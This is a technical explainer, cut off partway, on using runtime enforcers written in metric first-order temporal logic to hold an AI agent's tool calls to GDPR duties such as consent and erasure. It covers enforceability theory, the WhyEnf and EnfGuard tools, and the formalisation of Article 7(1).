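# Runtime Enforcement of Legal Provisions as a Check on AI Agents

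## What runtime enforcement is and which legal duties it would check

Runtime enforcement is a computer science technique for making a running program follow a written rule. A second program, the enforcer, receives reports of what the first is doing or is about to do, compares them with the rule, and blocks any action that would break it. The enforcer can also order actions that the rule requires, such as deleting a record. Researchers first developed the technique for computer security and later tried it on data-protection law. An organisation that deploys an AI agent might also use an enforcer to hold the agent to the organisation's legal duties. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that acts by calling tools such as email, databases and payment services.

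### A ticket seller and its duties

Suppose a company that sells concert tickets in the European Union deploys an AI agent that answers customers, reads their records and emails them. One customer, Alice, bought two tickets last spring. The agent can look up her address and purchases and email her about a cancelled concert, a refund or next season's programme. Nobody at the company reads the messages before they go out.

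Most of what the company owes Alice comes from the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the GDPR. Its definitions are wide. Personal data, in the text printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2016), means "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", and processing includes collecting, storing, consulting, using, disclosing and erasing such data. The agent therefore processes personal data as soon as it opens Alice's record, before it has written a word to her. The duties fall on the "controller", the body that determines the purposes and means of the processing, which here is the ticket seller. Four of them recur throughout the subject:

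- The company needs a legal basis for every use of personal data. Consent is one. Another is that the use is necessary to perform a contract, which covers sending Alice the tickets she paid for.
- It needs her consent before it sends her marketing email. This rule comes from a separate law, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which has an exception for sellers who write to existing customers about similar products. Suppose that this seller relies on consent alone. Alice can withdraw it at any time.
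- It must erase her data on request, where one of the grounds in Article 17 applies, and do so "without undue delay".
- Where it relies on consent, it must be able to demonstrate that she gave it. An agent that remembers a customer saying yes in a chat is of little use to the company if no record of the answer survives.

Some of this law may change, so anyone who turns these provisions into code has to expect to revise it. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), a press notice of 21 October, announced the member states' negotiating position on amendments to the EU's data-protection and privacy rules. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported a day later that the Council would keep the existing definition of personal data, and that talks could not start until the European Parliament had settled its own position.

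### Events, traces, monitors and enforcers

An enforcer works on records of actions. Computer scientists call one such record an event: a name for the kind of action, followed by its details, or arguments. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, give the example of a website using a customer's birthday for advertising, where the arguments are the website, the birthday, the customer and the purpose. A trace is the time-stamped sequence of events that a system produces. In March the ticket seller's trace might contain these entries about Alice:

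| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March, 10:00 | consent(Alice, marketing) |
| 3 March, 09:00 | use(email address, Alice, marketing) |
| 5 March, 14:00 | revoke(Alice, marketing) |
| 6 March, 09:00 | use(email address, Alice, marketing) |
| 7 March, 11:00 | erasure_request(email address, Alice) |

Formally, a trace is a sequence of pairs (τ₁, D₁), (τ₂, D₂), …, where each τ is a time, each D is the set of events reported at that time, and the times never decrease. A policy is a formal rule that divides all possible traces into permitted and forbidden ones. A policy that requires current consent for marketing permits the trace through its third entry but forbids it once the fourth arrives, because Alice had withdrawn her consent the day before.

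A monitor is a program that detects such a violation and reports it. Arfelt, Basin and Debois ran a monitor called MonPoly over the case log of a Danish foundation that awards grants (*Monitoring the GDPR*, 2019). The log held 12,151 events about 587 applications. Its findings included eight applications that the applicants had retracted but the foundation had never deleted, and one payment for an application with no recorded approval. The log dates from before the GDPR applied, so the foundation had broken no duty under it. The exercise still shows the limit of detection, because the foundation had already made the payment when the monitor reported the missing approval. A monitor can also run live, alongside the system. It would then flag the email of 6 March within moments, but Alice would still receive the email.

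An enforcer must be notified of the email before the agent's software sends it, so that it can order the software to stop. This requires the software to cooperate, and Hublet and colleagues sort events by how much control the software can give the enforcer. Some events are only observable. The company cannot make Alice consent or prevent her from changing her mind, so the enforcer just records what she does. Other events are suppressable, meaning that the enforcer can block them, typically because the software asks permission before each use of data. Others are causable, meaning that the enforcer can make them happen. If the software offers a command for erasing a given record, the enforcer can issue that command itself when the deadline for Alice's request of 7 March is about to pass. Whether the enforcer can guarantee a particular rule depends on how the rule is built and on which events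 fall into which class.

In law, "enforcement" usually means officials acting against a violation that is under way or already over, for instance by imposing a fine, while in computer science it means preventing the violation. The ticket seller's enforcer has no public authority and does not punish anyone. If it had let the email of 6 March through, a data-protection authority might have opened a case against the company, which would be enforcement in the legal sense.

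The case for technical enforcement rests partly on the record of legal enforcement. Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Enforcing the GDPR* (2023), count nearly €3 billion in GDPR fines between July 2018 and May 2023 and note that violations remained ubiquitous. They doubt that audits and fines after the event can achieve compliance at scale. The figures cannot show how many violations the fines deterred, so they are better evidence for adding technical prevention than for relying less on authorities.

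### A language for rules about order and time

A policy has to be exact enough for a program to evaluate. The GDPR projects of 2019, 2023 and 2024 all wrote theirs in metric first-order temporal logic, or MFOTL. It is "first-order" because its formulas contain variables that range over people, data and purposes. It is "temporal" because they can speak of earlier and later, and "metric" because they can set limits in days or seconds. Arfelt and colleagues chose it because the GDPR itself deals in events, the data that belong to them and their timing. Five of its operators carry most of the weight:

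| Operator | When it is true | On the ticket seller's trace |
|---|---|---|
| ALWAYS φ | φ holds now and at every later moment | The rule binds the agent for as long as it runs |
| ONCE φ | φ holds now or held at some earlier moment | Alice has at some time consented |
| φ SINCE ψ | ψ held at some moment up to now, and φ has held at every moment after that one | Alice consented and has not withdrawn since |
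| EVENTUALLY[0,30d] φ | φ holds now or at some moment in the next 30 days | The company deletes her address in time |
| FORALL x. φ | φ holds whatever x stands for | The rule covers every customer |

The letters φ and ψ stand for any formula. With them one can write down the requirement that consent must precede any use of data. This version adapts the example that Hublet and colleagues give:

```
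ALWAYS FORALL item, person, purpose.
  use(item, person, purpose) IMPLIES ONCE consent(person, purpose)
```

The formula means that, at all times, if the company uses any item of a person's data for any purpose, then that person has consented to that purpose, at that moment or earlier. The same person and purpose appear in both the "if" and "then" parts, so another customer's consent doesn't allow the company to use Alice's address, and her own consent to another purpose doesn't allow its use for marketing.

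Tried on the trace above, the formula correctly permits the email of 3 March. It also permits the one of 6 March. ONCE looks for a consent anywhere in the past and finds the entry of 1 March, and the withdrawal makes no difference to it. The repair is to replace the last part with SINCE:

```
(NOT revoke(person, purpose)) SINCE consent(person, purpose)
```

The enforcer now has to find a consent with no withdrawal after it. On 6 March there is none, so it blocks the email. If Alice signs up again on 10 March, the condition holds again and marketing may resume. Arfelt and colleagues use this pattern for the right to withdraw consent in Article 7(3). They also allow data to be used where the organisation has claimed another legal ground. Without that alternative, a consent rule would stop the agent from sending Alice the tickets she had bought.

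The full definition of SINCE also allows time limits. The formula φ SINCE[I] ψ, where I is an interval, is true at position i of a trace if ψ holds at some position j no later than i, the elapsed time τᵢ − τⱼ lies in I, and φ holds at every position after j up to and including i. ONCE is the special case in which φ is always true. EVENTUALLY comes from UNTIL, the forward-looking counterpart of SINCE.

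The duty to erase data shows why the time limits are needed. Arfelt and colleagues formalize it as "a deletion request implies EVENTUALLY[0,30d] a deletion". They take the 30 days from a GDPR recital that refers to at most one month. Under this rule, Alice's request of 7 March must be fulfilled by 6 April. Without the interval, no finite trace could prove a violation, because a company that never deletes anything could claim on any given day that the deletion is still to come.

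### Why an agent's tool calls look like events

An AI agent acts on the outside world through tool calls. To send an email, its language model generates a request that names a tool and fills in the arguments, and an ordinary program then executes the request. A tool call has the same form as an event, a name with arguments, and it passes through software that the company controls before anything irreversible happens. An enforcer at that point needs to detect only that the agent is about to write to Alice, and does not need information about why the model chose to do so.

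Earlier work on American privacy law centred on a very similar action. *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) represents each disclosure as send(p₁, p₂, m), meaning that p₁ sends message m to p₂. A second predicate, maysend, is true of exactly the transmissions that the law allows. Compliance then requires one formula to hold: at every time, for all senders, recipients and messages, send implies maysend. The formula fits the ticket seller if p₁ is the agent and p₂ is Alice.

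The likeness is one of form, however, and some legally relevant content is missing. A call to an email tool contains an address and a text, but not necessarily the information that the text is marketing or that the recipient has withdrawn consent. Arfelt and colleagues found the same gap in ordinary logs, which seldom name actions such as "process data", and filled it with knowledge of the foundation's business. For example, they treated the entry "application received" as the applicant's consent, because nobody could submit the form without ticking a box. A lawyer might well ask whether a compulsory box yields consent that is "freely given", as the GDPR requires.

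The main doubt about runtime enforcement is that a logical formula needs events that either occurred or did not, while statutes use terms that leave some cases open, a property known as open texture. Competent lawyers might disagree about whether Alice's consent was freely given, whether the company's use of her purchase history was "necessary", and whether three weeks is an "undue delay". A program can check that someone entered a legal ground in the log but, as Arfelt and colleagues concede, not that the claim would hold up in court. Grimmelmann (2022), in *Programming Languages and Law*, holds that the areas of law most open to formalisation are those that use rules, such as "within 30 days", rather than standards, such as "without undue delay". If the duties that matter most to a deploying organisation depend on standards, an enforcer may ensure compliance only with the easier duties,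 or may apply a reading that a court later rejects.

### Law written in logic, 1986 to 2023

Programmers faced this difficulty long before AI agents existed. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) translated a large part of the 1981 Act into Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of rules of the form "A if B and C". One rule made a person a citizen if that person was born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force and had a parent who was then a citizen or settled there. The program prompted its user for the facts and derived the answer. For vague conditions such as good character, it assumed that the condition held and attached a proviso to the result, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. The Act suited this approach because it was fairly self-contained and had no case law when the group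 began in 1983. The program also determined a person's status rather than supervising conduct, so it could return an open question to the user, whereas an enforcer with an email waiting must either release it or hold it.

Work on US health and financial privacy law made the step from status to conduct. In *A Formalization of HIPAA for a Medical Messaging System*, Lam, Mitchell and Sundaram (2009) wrote part of HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, in a restricted form of Prolog and tried it in a prototype messaging system for a hospital's web portal. A year later, DeYoung and colleagues formalized every provision on the transmission of information in the main privacy sections of HIPAA and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), which governs financial institutions. Their formalization filled about 120 pages, including the legal text and explanations. It used operators for past and future because these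 laws, too, contain conditions such as a customer having had an earlier chance to opt out. They made a preliminary estimate that 47 of 84 HIPAA clauses and 12 of 15 GLBA clauses could be enforced with little or no auditing of each transmission. They sketched how enforcement could work but had no running system, and their count leaves out sections that impose abstract demands, such as developing standards to keep customer records secure.

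For the GDPR, monitoring came before enforcement, with the 2019 study of the grant-giving foundation. In 2023 Hublet and colleagues published the first enforceable specification of a core set of the regulation's provisions, including consent, erasure and the right to object. They ran it on three web applications: a microblogging service, a conference-management system and a health-record manager. Their enforcer blocked uses of data that lacked consent or another claimed legal ground, and ordered erasures when users requested them. All three applications were conventional programs in which every output carried a purpose label, such as service or marketing. The ticket seller's agent composes its messages as it goes, so a single reply may serve both purposes, for example by answering a question about a refund and then adding an offer for next season.

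## Deciding whether a rule can be enforced

The ticket seller now has two formal rules: no marketing email without current consent, and erasure within 30 days of a request. An enforcer might guarantee the first by blocking emails that lack consent. Blocking can't enforce the second, because the company can break it by doing nothing. Since 2000, researchers have worked out which rules an enforcer can guarantee, for increasingly realistic kinds of enforcer.

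### Halting a program

The simplest enforcer can only stop the program. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies enforcers that watch each step a program is about to take and terminate the program if that step would break the policy. Firewalls and operating-system access checks belong to this class.

Schneider described such enforcers as security automata, which consist of states and permitted moves between them. For example, a policy might forbid a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton for this policy has two states, "no file read" and "file read". The first permits every step, and reading a file moves the automaton to the second, which permits every step except sending. An attempt to send in the second state ends the program. The marketing rule similarly has two states for each customer. Consent moves the automaton to the state that permits the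 email, and withdrawal moves it back.

Schneider proved that enforcers of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are policies that rule out some identifiable bad event. More exactly, every trace that breaks a safety property has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. If Γ is the set of permitted traces and σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ, then:

```
if σ is not in Γ, there is some i such that,
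for every continuation τ, σ[..i] followed by τ is not in Γ
```

A rule against sending email without consent is broken at a specific moment, when the email is sent, but a duty to erase data that sets no deadline has no such moment. In Schneider's commercial example, where a seller has taken payment, a halting enforcer can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

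A deadline turns the duty into a safety property, but an enforcer still can't ensure compliance by halting the program. Schneider considered a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. The violation happens at a definite moment, but time keeps passing after the program stops. If the limit were a number of program steps, the enforcer could prevent the violation by halting the program before the last one. Legal deadlines are counted in days, so an agent halted before it erases the data will still miss the deadline.

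Some policies fall outside this framework because no single trace shows whether the program has complied. Schneider's example is information flow. Whether a program leaks a secret depends partly on what it would have output if the secret had been different. A duty not to discriminate may raise the same problem, since compliance can depend on how the agent would have treated another customer.

### Suppressing and inserting actions

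Stopping the whole agent because of one email is crude. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) described enforcers that can intervene without stopping the program, and *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) developed the idea further. An edit automaton reads the program's sequence of actions and produces an edited one. It can terminate the program, suppress one action and let the program continue, or insert actions the program never attempted.

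Edit automata can enforce some policies that are not safety properties, because they can hold actions back. Suppose a rule requires the ticket seller to eventually issue a ticket for every card charge. An edit automaton could suppress the charge, wait until the agent issues the ticket, and then insert the charge immediately before it. If the agent never issues one, the customer pays nothing and the rule still holds. The method assumes that the agent can continue in the meantime as if the payment had gone through, which many payment systems would not allow. Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025), call this kind of buffering unrealistic and note that later models dropped it.

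### Actions that an enforcer can only observe

Schneider had seen that an enforcer cannot stop time, but his formal condition did not separate actions by how far the enforcer controls them. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), divided actions into controllable ones and only-observable ones, and placed clock ticks among the latter. They compared two rules:

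- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least 3 time units. This is enforceable, because the enforcer can see the failure, count the ticks and prevent any login that comes too early.
- The system must answer every request with a delivery within 3 time units. This is not enforceable by halting. After a request and three ticks the trace is still permitted, since the delivery may yet come. The fourth tick breaks the rule, and the enforcer cannot prevent a tick.

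Schneider's condition was necessary but not sufficient. Basin and colleagues showed that a halting enforcer can enforce a policy if and only if the policy meets three requirements. First, every forbidden trace must become irreparable at a controllable action. Second, a program must be able to decide whether a finite trace is the beginning of a permitted one. Third, the empty trace must be permitted, so that the system starts out compliant.

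Current tools combine this division with the powers of edit automata, which gives the observable, suppressable and causable events of the previous section. An event can be both suppressable and causable, such as sending an email when the enforcer can block the agent's messages and send its own. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) generalised the division to a lattice, a partial ordering of actions by the enforcer's degree of control. *Refinement of Legal Specifications in the Lex Programming Language* (Degelo, 2025) describes a version that also allows for events the enforcer may be unable to observe. For example, the enforcer could not observe a telephone call in which Alice withdraws her consent unless an employee entered it in the system.

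### Soundness and transparency

Let σ be the trace that the system would produce on its own, E(σ) the trace that results when enforcer E intervenes, and P the set of permitted traces. Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (2024), use these definitions:

- E is **sound** for P if E(σ) is in P for every infinite trace σ.
- E is **transparent** for P if E(σ) = σ for every σ in P.
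- P is **enforceable** if some sound enforcer for it exists.

The traces are infinite because a running service has no planned end. Soundness covers every trace, including those a well-behaved agent would probably never produce.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve for some rules. An enforcer that blocks every email is sound for the marketing rule but useless to the ticket seller. It is not transparent, because it also blocks newsletters to customers who still consent to them. But transparency, as defined, applies only to traces that contain no violation. If the agent attempts one unlawful email, the enforcer could block all later emails to everyone and still count as transparent. An operator who wants every lawful message to go out therefore has to check how a particular tool responds to a violation.

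Only safety properties have transparent enforcers. For example, a company may have a duty to erase data at some time, with no deadline. To guarantee compliance, the enforcer must eventually erase the data itself. But whatever date it picks, the company might have erased the data a day later without help, in which case the enforcer would have changed a compliant trace.

*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) adds a condition called non-intrusion, which forbids the enforcer from inserting events while the output would stay compliant without them. For Alice's request, the enforcer would have to wait until the last permitted moment. This keeps interference low but fits poorly with a legal duty to act "without undue delay".

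### Reactive and proactive commands

In the 2024 model, the system reports a set of events D and the enforcer answers with a reactive command. The command names a set D_S of reported events to suppress and a set D_C of events to cause, and the system then performs

```
(D without D_S) together with D_C
```

The system must report a suppressable action before taking it and wait for the answer. It may report other actions after taking them, in which case D_S is empty and the enforcer can only add corrective actions.

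The enforcer can issue a proactive command without first receiving a report. Before each tick of the clock, it may order the system to perform some causable events, or it may do nothing. The enforcer needs this power to enforce duties with deadlines. If Alice's 30 days run out while the agent is idle, an enforcer that only responds to reports would miss the deadline.

The enforcer's guarantee concerns the trace it receives. It carries over to the system itself only if the reported order of events matches the real order and the enforcer keeps pace with the clock. Hublet and colleagues express the second requirement as an inequality:

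```
t > δ_S + 2·δ_SE + δ_E
```

Here t is the time between two ticks, δ_S the longest time the system needs to report events and process the answer, δ_SE the longest communication time in one direction, and δ_E the enforcer's longest delay. With 50 milliseconds for the system, 20 in each direction and 100 for the enforcer, the total is 190 milliseconds, well under the interval of a clock that ticks once a second.

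### Testing the form of a rule

An operator would like a program that takes any rule and a list of what the enforcer can block or cause, and determines whether the rule is enforceable. Such programs exist for rules without variables. Basin and colleagues showed that the problem is decidable for halting enforcers when the rules are written in a temporal logic with only fixed propositions. The problem is PSPACE-complete without time limits and EXPSPACE-complete with them, so the memory needed may grow exponentially with the length of a rule that contains time limits.

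MFOTL has variables that range over infinitely many possible people and items, and no program can decide for every MFOTL formula whether it is enforceable. Hublet and colleagues credit this result to *Real-Time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Hublet, Basin and Krstić, 2022). Suppose a formula ψ describes a single moment and involves only events that an enforcer can observe but not control. The enforcer cannot affect whether ψ is true, so "ALWAYS ψ" is enforceable only if ψ is true of every possible finite set of events. A program that could test every MFOTL formula for enforceability could therefore also test whether any given first-order formula is true in all finite cases, which Boris Trakhtenbrot proved impossible in 1950.

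The way round the problem is to test the form of a rule instead of its meaning. The 2024 paper defines a fragment called EMFOTL, for enforceable MFOTL, by means of typing rules. These rules work upwards from the single events to the whole formula and determine at each level whether the enforcer can make that part true or false. The main ones are, in words:

| Form of the rule | The enforcer can guarantee it if |
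|---|---|
| NOT A | it can suppress A |
| A AND B | it can guarantee both A and B |
| A IMPLIES B | it can suppress A or cause B |
| EVENTUALLY[0,b] B | it can cause B, and b is finite |
| A SINCE B | it can cause B now, and the time limit allows B to occur now |
| ALWAYS A | it can guarantee A at every moment |
| FORALL x. A | it can guarantee A for each x, and every x that could require action has already appeared |

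The entry for SINCE is there because no enforcer can change the past. If the log contains no valid consent from Alice, only a new consent can make "consented and has not withdrawn since" true. The enforcer cannot produce that consent, so it must satisfy the implication by suppressing the email.

EVENTUALLY has a finite deadline because an enforcer could otherwise postpone the action forever. Prohibitions need no end date, since the enforcer can suppress each attempt as it occurs.

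The condition on FORALL is called past-guardedness. The rule "everyone who has not consented must receive a privacy notice" fails it, because infinitely many possible names satisfy "has not consented" and the enforcer would have to send infinitely many notices. The rule "every customer who has opened an account and has not consented must receive a privacy notice" meets the condition, because the trace contains only finitely many customers at any time.

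Tools that only detect violations need similar restrictions. In *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies* (2014), Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues devised a check on how a rule is written, which ensures that a monitor has to try only finitely many values. They applied their monitor to rules from the US health and financial privacy laws. One of these rules requires a financial institution that discloses personal information to an unaffiliated company to have already notified the consumer or to do so within 30 days. If no notice appears in the log, the monitor has to wait until the 30 days have passed before it can report a violation. An enforcer that can send the notice could do so before the period ends.

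A formula that passes the typing rules has a sound enforcer, but a formula that fails them may have one too. For example, "If Alice consents, then Alice consents" can never be false, so enforcing it requires no action. It still fails the typing rules when consent is only observable, because the enforcer can neither suppress consent nor cause it.

A more practical difficulty is that the rules let the enforcer either cause or suppress events with a given name, but not both within the same formula. This restriction is meant to exclude contradictions such as "A AND NOT A". But suppose the ticket seller's enforcer must block marketing emails and must also email customers after a data breach. If both kinds of email are events called `send_email`, the combined formula fails the check, although the two duties never conflict. The company can avoid this by giving the two kinds different event names.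 Hublet and colleagues list a more flexible treatment as a possible extension.

### Forty days of Alice's data

Both of the ticket seller's rules fit the fragment. The first adapts a formula that Degelo uses as an example:

```
ALWAYS FORALL person.
  send_email(person, marketing) IMPLIES
    (NOT revoke(person, marketing)) SINCE consent(person, marketing)

ALWAYS FORALL item, person.
  erasure_request(item, person) IMPLIES
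    EVENTUALLY[0,30d] erase(item, person)
```

Suppose the enforcer can suppress `send_email`, cause `erase`, and only observe the other three events. The clock ticks once a day. The first rule passes because the enforcer can suppress the "if" part. The second passes because the enforcer can cause the erasure, the deadline is finite, and every item and person concerned has appeared in a request.

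| Day | What the enforcer receives | Duties outstanding afterwards | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | consent(Alice, marketing) | None | None needed |
| 5 | revoke(Alice, marketing) | None | None needed |
| 6 | send_email(Alice, marketing), before sending | None | Suppress the email |
| 10 | erasure_request(address, Alice) | Erase within 30 days | None yet |
| 11 | Clock only | Erase within 29 days | None |
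| 39 | Clock only | Erase within 1 day | None |
| 40 | Clock only, last moment before day 41 | None | Cause erase(address, Alice) |

On day 6 Alice's consent is no longer in effect, so the enforcer orders the software to suppress the email, and the final trace's entry for day 6 contains no email.

The request on day 10 does not yet break any rule, so the enforcer only stores an obligation to erase the address within 30 days. The remaining period shrinks each day until it reaches zero on day 40, when the enforcer has to cause the erasure before the clock advances. If the agent had already erased the address on day 20, the enforcer would have dropped the obligation and issued no command. Hublet and colleagues work through the same pattern, with a request at time 10 and a deletion at time 40.

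Causing one event can trigger another rule. If a third rule required the company to log a confirmation with every erasure, the erasure command on day 40 would break that rule unless the enforcer also caused the confirmation. The algorithm therefore repeats its check, adding commands until all the rules hold at the same time.

### The same rule when email is only observable

Now suppose that the software reports emails only after sending them, with everything else unchanged. On day 6, the report reaches the enforcer after Alice has already received the email. The enforcer cannot remove the email from the trace, and it could satisfy the rule only by producing a new consent from Alice, which it cannot do. The resulting trace is forbidden whichever enforcer the company installs. Soundness requires a permitted result for every possible trace, so this one case shows that the rule is unenforceable.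 The change does not affect the erasure rule.

WhyEnf, the tool that accompanies the 2024 paper, includes a type checker that identifies such failures before the system runs. The paper discusses a similar rule that requires earlier consent or a claimed legal ground for any use of data. If data use is only observable, the checker reports that the rule is unenforceable and suggests making data use suppressable, or making consent or the legal ground causable. These repairs are equally good logically but not legally, because an enforcer that "causes" consent would write into the log a consent that nobody gave. Somebody who knows the law therefore has to approve the list of causable events as well as the formulas.

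The company could fall back on a weaker rule, such as "if the agent emails someone without valid consent, the system must alert the data-protection officer within an hour". This rule is enforceable if the alert is causable, but it only limits the damage.

An enforcer may also be able to suppress an event on one route but fail to see it on another. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and that a rule about sending has to cover them all. If the ticket seller's agent can send mail both through its email tool and by running a script, controlling the tool alone does not make email suppressable. *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement* (Hublet, Basin and colleagues, 2025) leaves it to developers to ensure that actions report the right events.

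### What WhyEnf and EnfGuard can enforce

WhyEnf was the first tool to enforce MFOTL rules proactively. Hublet and colleagues tried it on seven formulas that Arfelt and colleagues had written for the GDPR, using the log of the Danish grant-giving foundation. After preparation the log held 5,630 events over 515 days. They assumed that the enforcer could suppress uses of data and could cause deletions, notices to users and notices to third parties. Six of the seven formulas proved enforceable:

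| Principle | The formula in words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Use data only after consent or a claimed legal ground | Enforceable by suppressing the use |
| Consent | The same, but a withdrawal cancels consent | Enforceable by suppressing the use |
| Information | Inform people before or directly after collecting their data | Enforceable by causing the notice |
| Deletion | Delete data within 30 days of a request | Enforceable by causing the deletion |
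| Sharing | Within 30 days of a deletion request, notify third parties that received the data | Enforceable by causing the notice |
| Storage limitation | Delete all collected data eventually | Enforceable once someone adds a deadline |
| Data minimisation | Collect only data that the organisation eventually uses | Not enforceable |

To guarantee the minimisation formula, the enforcer would have to prevent the collection of data or force the organisation to use them, and it had neither power. Giving it the power to force the use of data would be a poor solution, because it could then make the organisation use people's data just to satisfy the formula.

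When the researchers replayed the log at 400,000 times its original speed, or about a fifth of a second per day of events, WhyEnf kept up on all six formulas. Its longest delay was 96 milliseconds, and its average delay on the most demanding formula was 20 milliseconds. The researchers had no access to the foundation's system, so the test measured the enforcer alone. A recorded log also cannot react to a blocked action by replanning and trying something else, as an AI agent may.

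EnfGuard, which Hublet and colleagues presented in 2025, accepts a larger language. Its rules can apply functions to values, count or average over events, and name parts of a formula. One example policy requires an alert when the servers of a data centre restart abnormally often within 30 minutes. A rule such as "if event number x occurs, cause event number x + 1" would make the enforcer cause new events for ever, so EnfGuard restricts the use of functions that can generate endless new values. It relies on users who write their own functions to declare correctly which ones cannot do this and to make sure that each one terminates.

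The evaluation covered 39 policies in six groups, including GDPR rules, data-usage rules from a Nokia phone-data project, operating rules for a distributed computing platform, and fraud detection. EnfGuard could express all 39, compared with 17 for WhyEnf. It enforced all but one, a rule for the computing platform, in real time. Its longest delay was under 20 milliseconds for most policies and over 100 milliseconds for four of the 38 it could enforce in real time. EnfGuard processed roughly 1,000 to 14,000 events per second for simple policies that needed few interventions, and 20 to 200 for policies that involved frequent counting or often required it to cause actions.

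On the GDPR consent rule, EnfGuard handled 1,619 events per second with a longest delay of 2 milliseconds, while WhyEnf handled 101 with a longest delay of 30 milliseconds. On the largest GDPR formula, the rates were 810 and 25 events per second. The foundation's log averaged one event every hour or two, and a language model often takes seconds to compose a reply, so the enforcer's speed is unlikely to be the obstacle for rules like the ticket seller's. The enforcer's powers over the system matter more, and the researchers had to assume those powers in these tests because they worked from recorded logs.

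The same evaluation found that WhyEnf, the older tool, returned incorrect results on two of the eleven Nokia policies and did not enforce the formula properly. Its developers had proved its algorithm sound, so the fault presumably lies in the code that implements it. An operator that relies on a proof of soundness still has to test the program.

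## Writing a legal provision as an enforceable formula

WhyEnf can check whether a formula is enforceable, but not whether it matches the law. If the ticket seller's engineer misreads a provision, a sound enforcer will apply the misreading to every customer. In *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, Hublet and colleagues describe a procedure meant to prevent this, in which a lawyer and an engineer write the rule together, as two programmers write code together in pair programming.

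### Four requirements and who can check them

The pair has to produce a list of events with the meaning of each, a policy, and a list of capabilities, which records whether the enforcer can observe, suppress or cause each event. The result must meet four requirements:

| Requirement | Meaning | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Enforceable | Some enforcer can guarantee the policy, given the capabilities | A program such as WhyEnf |
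| Instrumentable | The software really does report the events, and blocks or performs actions on command | The engineer |
| Faithful | The policy captures an acceptable reading of the law, and each event has a clear, precise meaning | The lawyer, with the engineer's help on precision |
| Understandable | Both experts can learn the notation with moderate training, and the policy is clear and small enough to grasp | Both |

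Faithfulness depends on the list of events as much as on the formula. If the documentation for `consent(person, purpose)` reads "the customer agrees to marketing", an engineer might attach that event to a compulsory box on the order form. That mistake is much less likely if the documentation reads "the customer ticks an optional box that was empty by default".

An acceptable reading may also be stricter than the law. The ticket seller could decide never to send marketing without consent, even where the exception for existing customers would allow it. That rule is simpler than the statute and keeps the company within it. Hublet and colleagues instead stayed close to the logical structure of the legal text, partly to compare their results with earlier formalisations.

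The pair first chooses a notation, then drafts the events and the policy, checking each draft for faithfulness and clarity. The engineer then sets the capabilities, and the tool checks whether the policy is enforceable. If it is not, Hublet and colleagues recommend trying the repair that changes the specification least:

1. **Extend the capabilities.** If the software reports emails only after sending them, the engineer can change it to ask permission first.
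2. **Rewrite the policy.** A duty to erase data "eventually" needs a deadline, which the lawyer has to accept.
3. **Change the events as well.** If the company cannot modify its email system, the rule could cover the agent's access to the customer's address, which the database may be able to refuse.

The procedure leaves the list of the enforcer's capabilities to the engineer, but the lawyer should see it too, because some capabilities have legal meaning. *Mechanizing Privacy by Design* (Basin, Hublet and colleagues, 2025) holds that an enforcer must never be able to cause consent events, since consent has to be free.

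### Article 7(1), from a flawed formula to an enforceable one

Hublet and colleagues tried the procedure on DAPRECO, a knowledge base of more than 900 formulas written by Robaldo, Bartolini and colleagues. Its creators say the formulas cover most of the GDPR except Articles 51 to 76, which mainly concern supervisory authorities. DAPRECO uses reified input/output logic, in which each rule pairs a condition with the duty that follows from it, and every action has an identifier that other parts of the formula can refer to. Hublet and colleagues wrote algorithms that turn these rules into ordinary "if… then" formulas and express their timing with MFOTL operators. This gave them MFOTL versions of 966 DAPRECO formulas.

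They then worked through Article 7(1), the duty of a controller that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate it. The makers of DAPRECO had used the same paragraph to show how they validated formulas with legal experts. With longer variable names, and with EXISTS meaning "for at least one value of", the converted formula looks like this:

```
ALWAYS
  (EXISTS processing, processor, item, person, purpose,
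          consent, link, nomination.
     PersonalDataProcessing(processing, processor, item)
     AND isBasedOn(processing, purpose)
     AND GiveConsent(act, person, consent)
     AND AuthorizedBy(link, purpose, consent)
     AND nominates(nomination, controller, processor)
     AND PersonalData(item, person)
     AND Purpose(purpose))
  IMPLIES
  (EXISTS ability, proof.
     AbleTo(ability, controller, proof)
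     AND Demonstrate(proof, controller, act))
```

In words, if a processor nominated by a controller processes someone's data for a purpose that the person's consent authorises, the controller must be able to demonstrate that the person gave that consent.

DAPRECO came without documentation of its events, so the researchers had to infer their meaning from how the formulas used them. In the formulas, `isBasedOn` links the processing to a purpose, and `AuthorizedBy` links the purpose to a consent, whereas the GDPR's wording links processing directly to consent. The consent event also did not record who received the consent. The researchers therefore made `isBasedOn` point directly to the act of consent, added a recipient and a purpose to `GiveConsent`, and introduced `hasPurpose` to link the processing to its purpose. These changes made `AuthorizedBy` and `Purpose` unnecessary.

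The more serious fault was that the formula ignored earlier consents. Without a temporal operator, an event in an MFOTL formula refers to the present moment, so the "if" part holds only when the person consents at the moment the company processes the data. Alice consented on 1 March and the company emailed her on 3 March. The trace contains no new consent on 3 March, so the "if" part is false and the company has no duty to demonstrate anything. Putting ONCE in front of `GiveConsent` makes earlier consents count.

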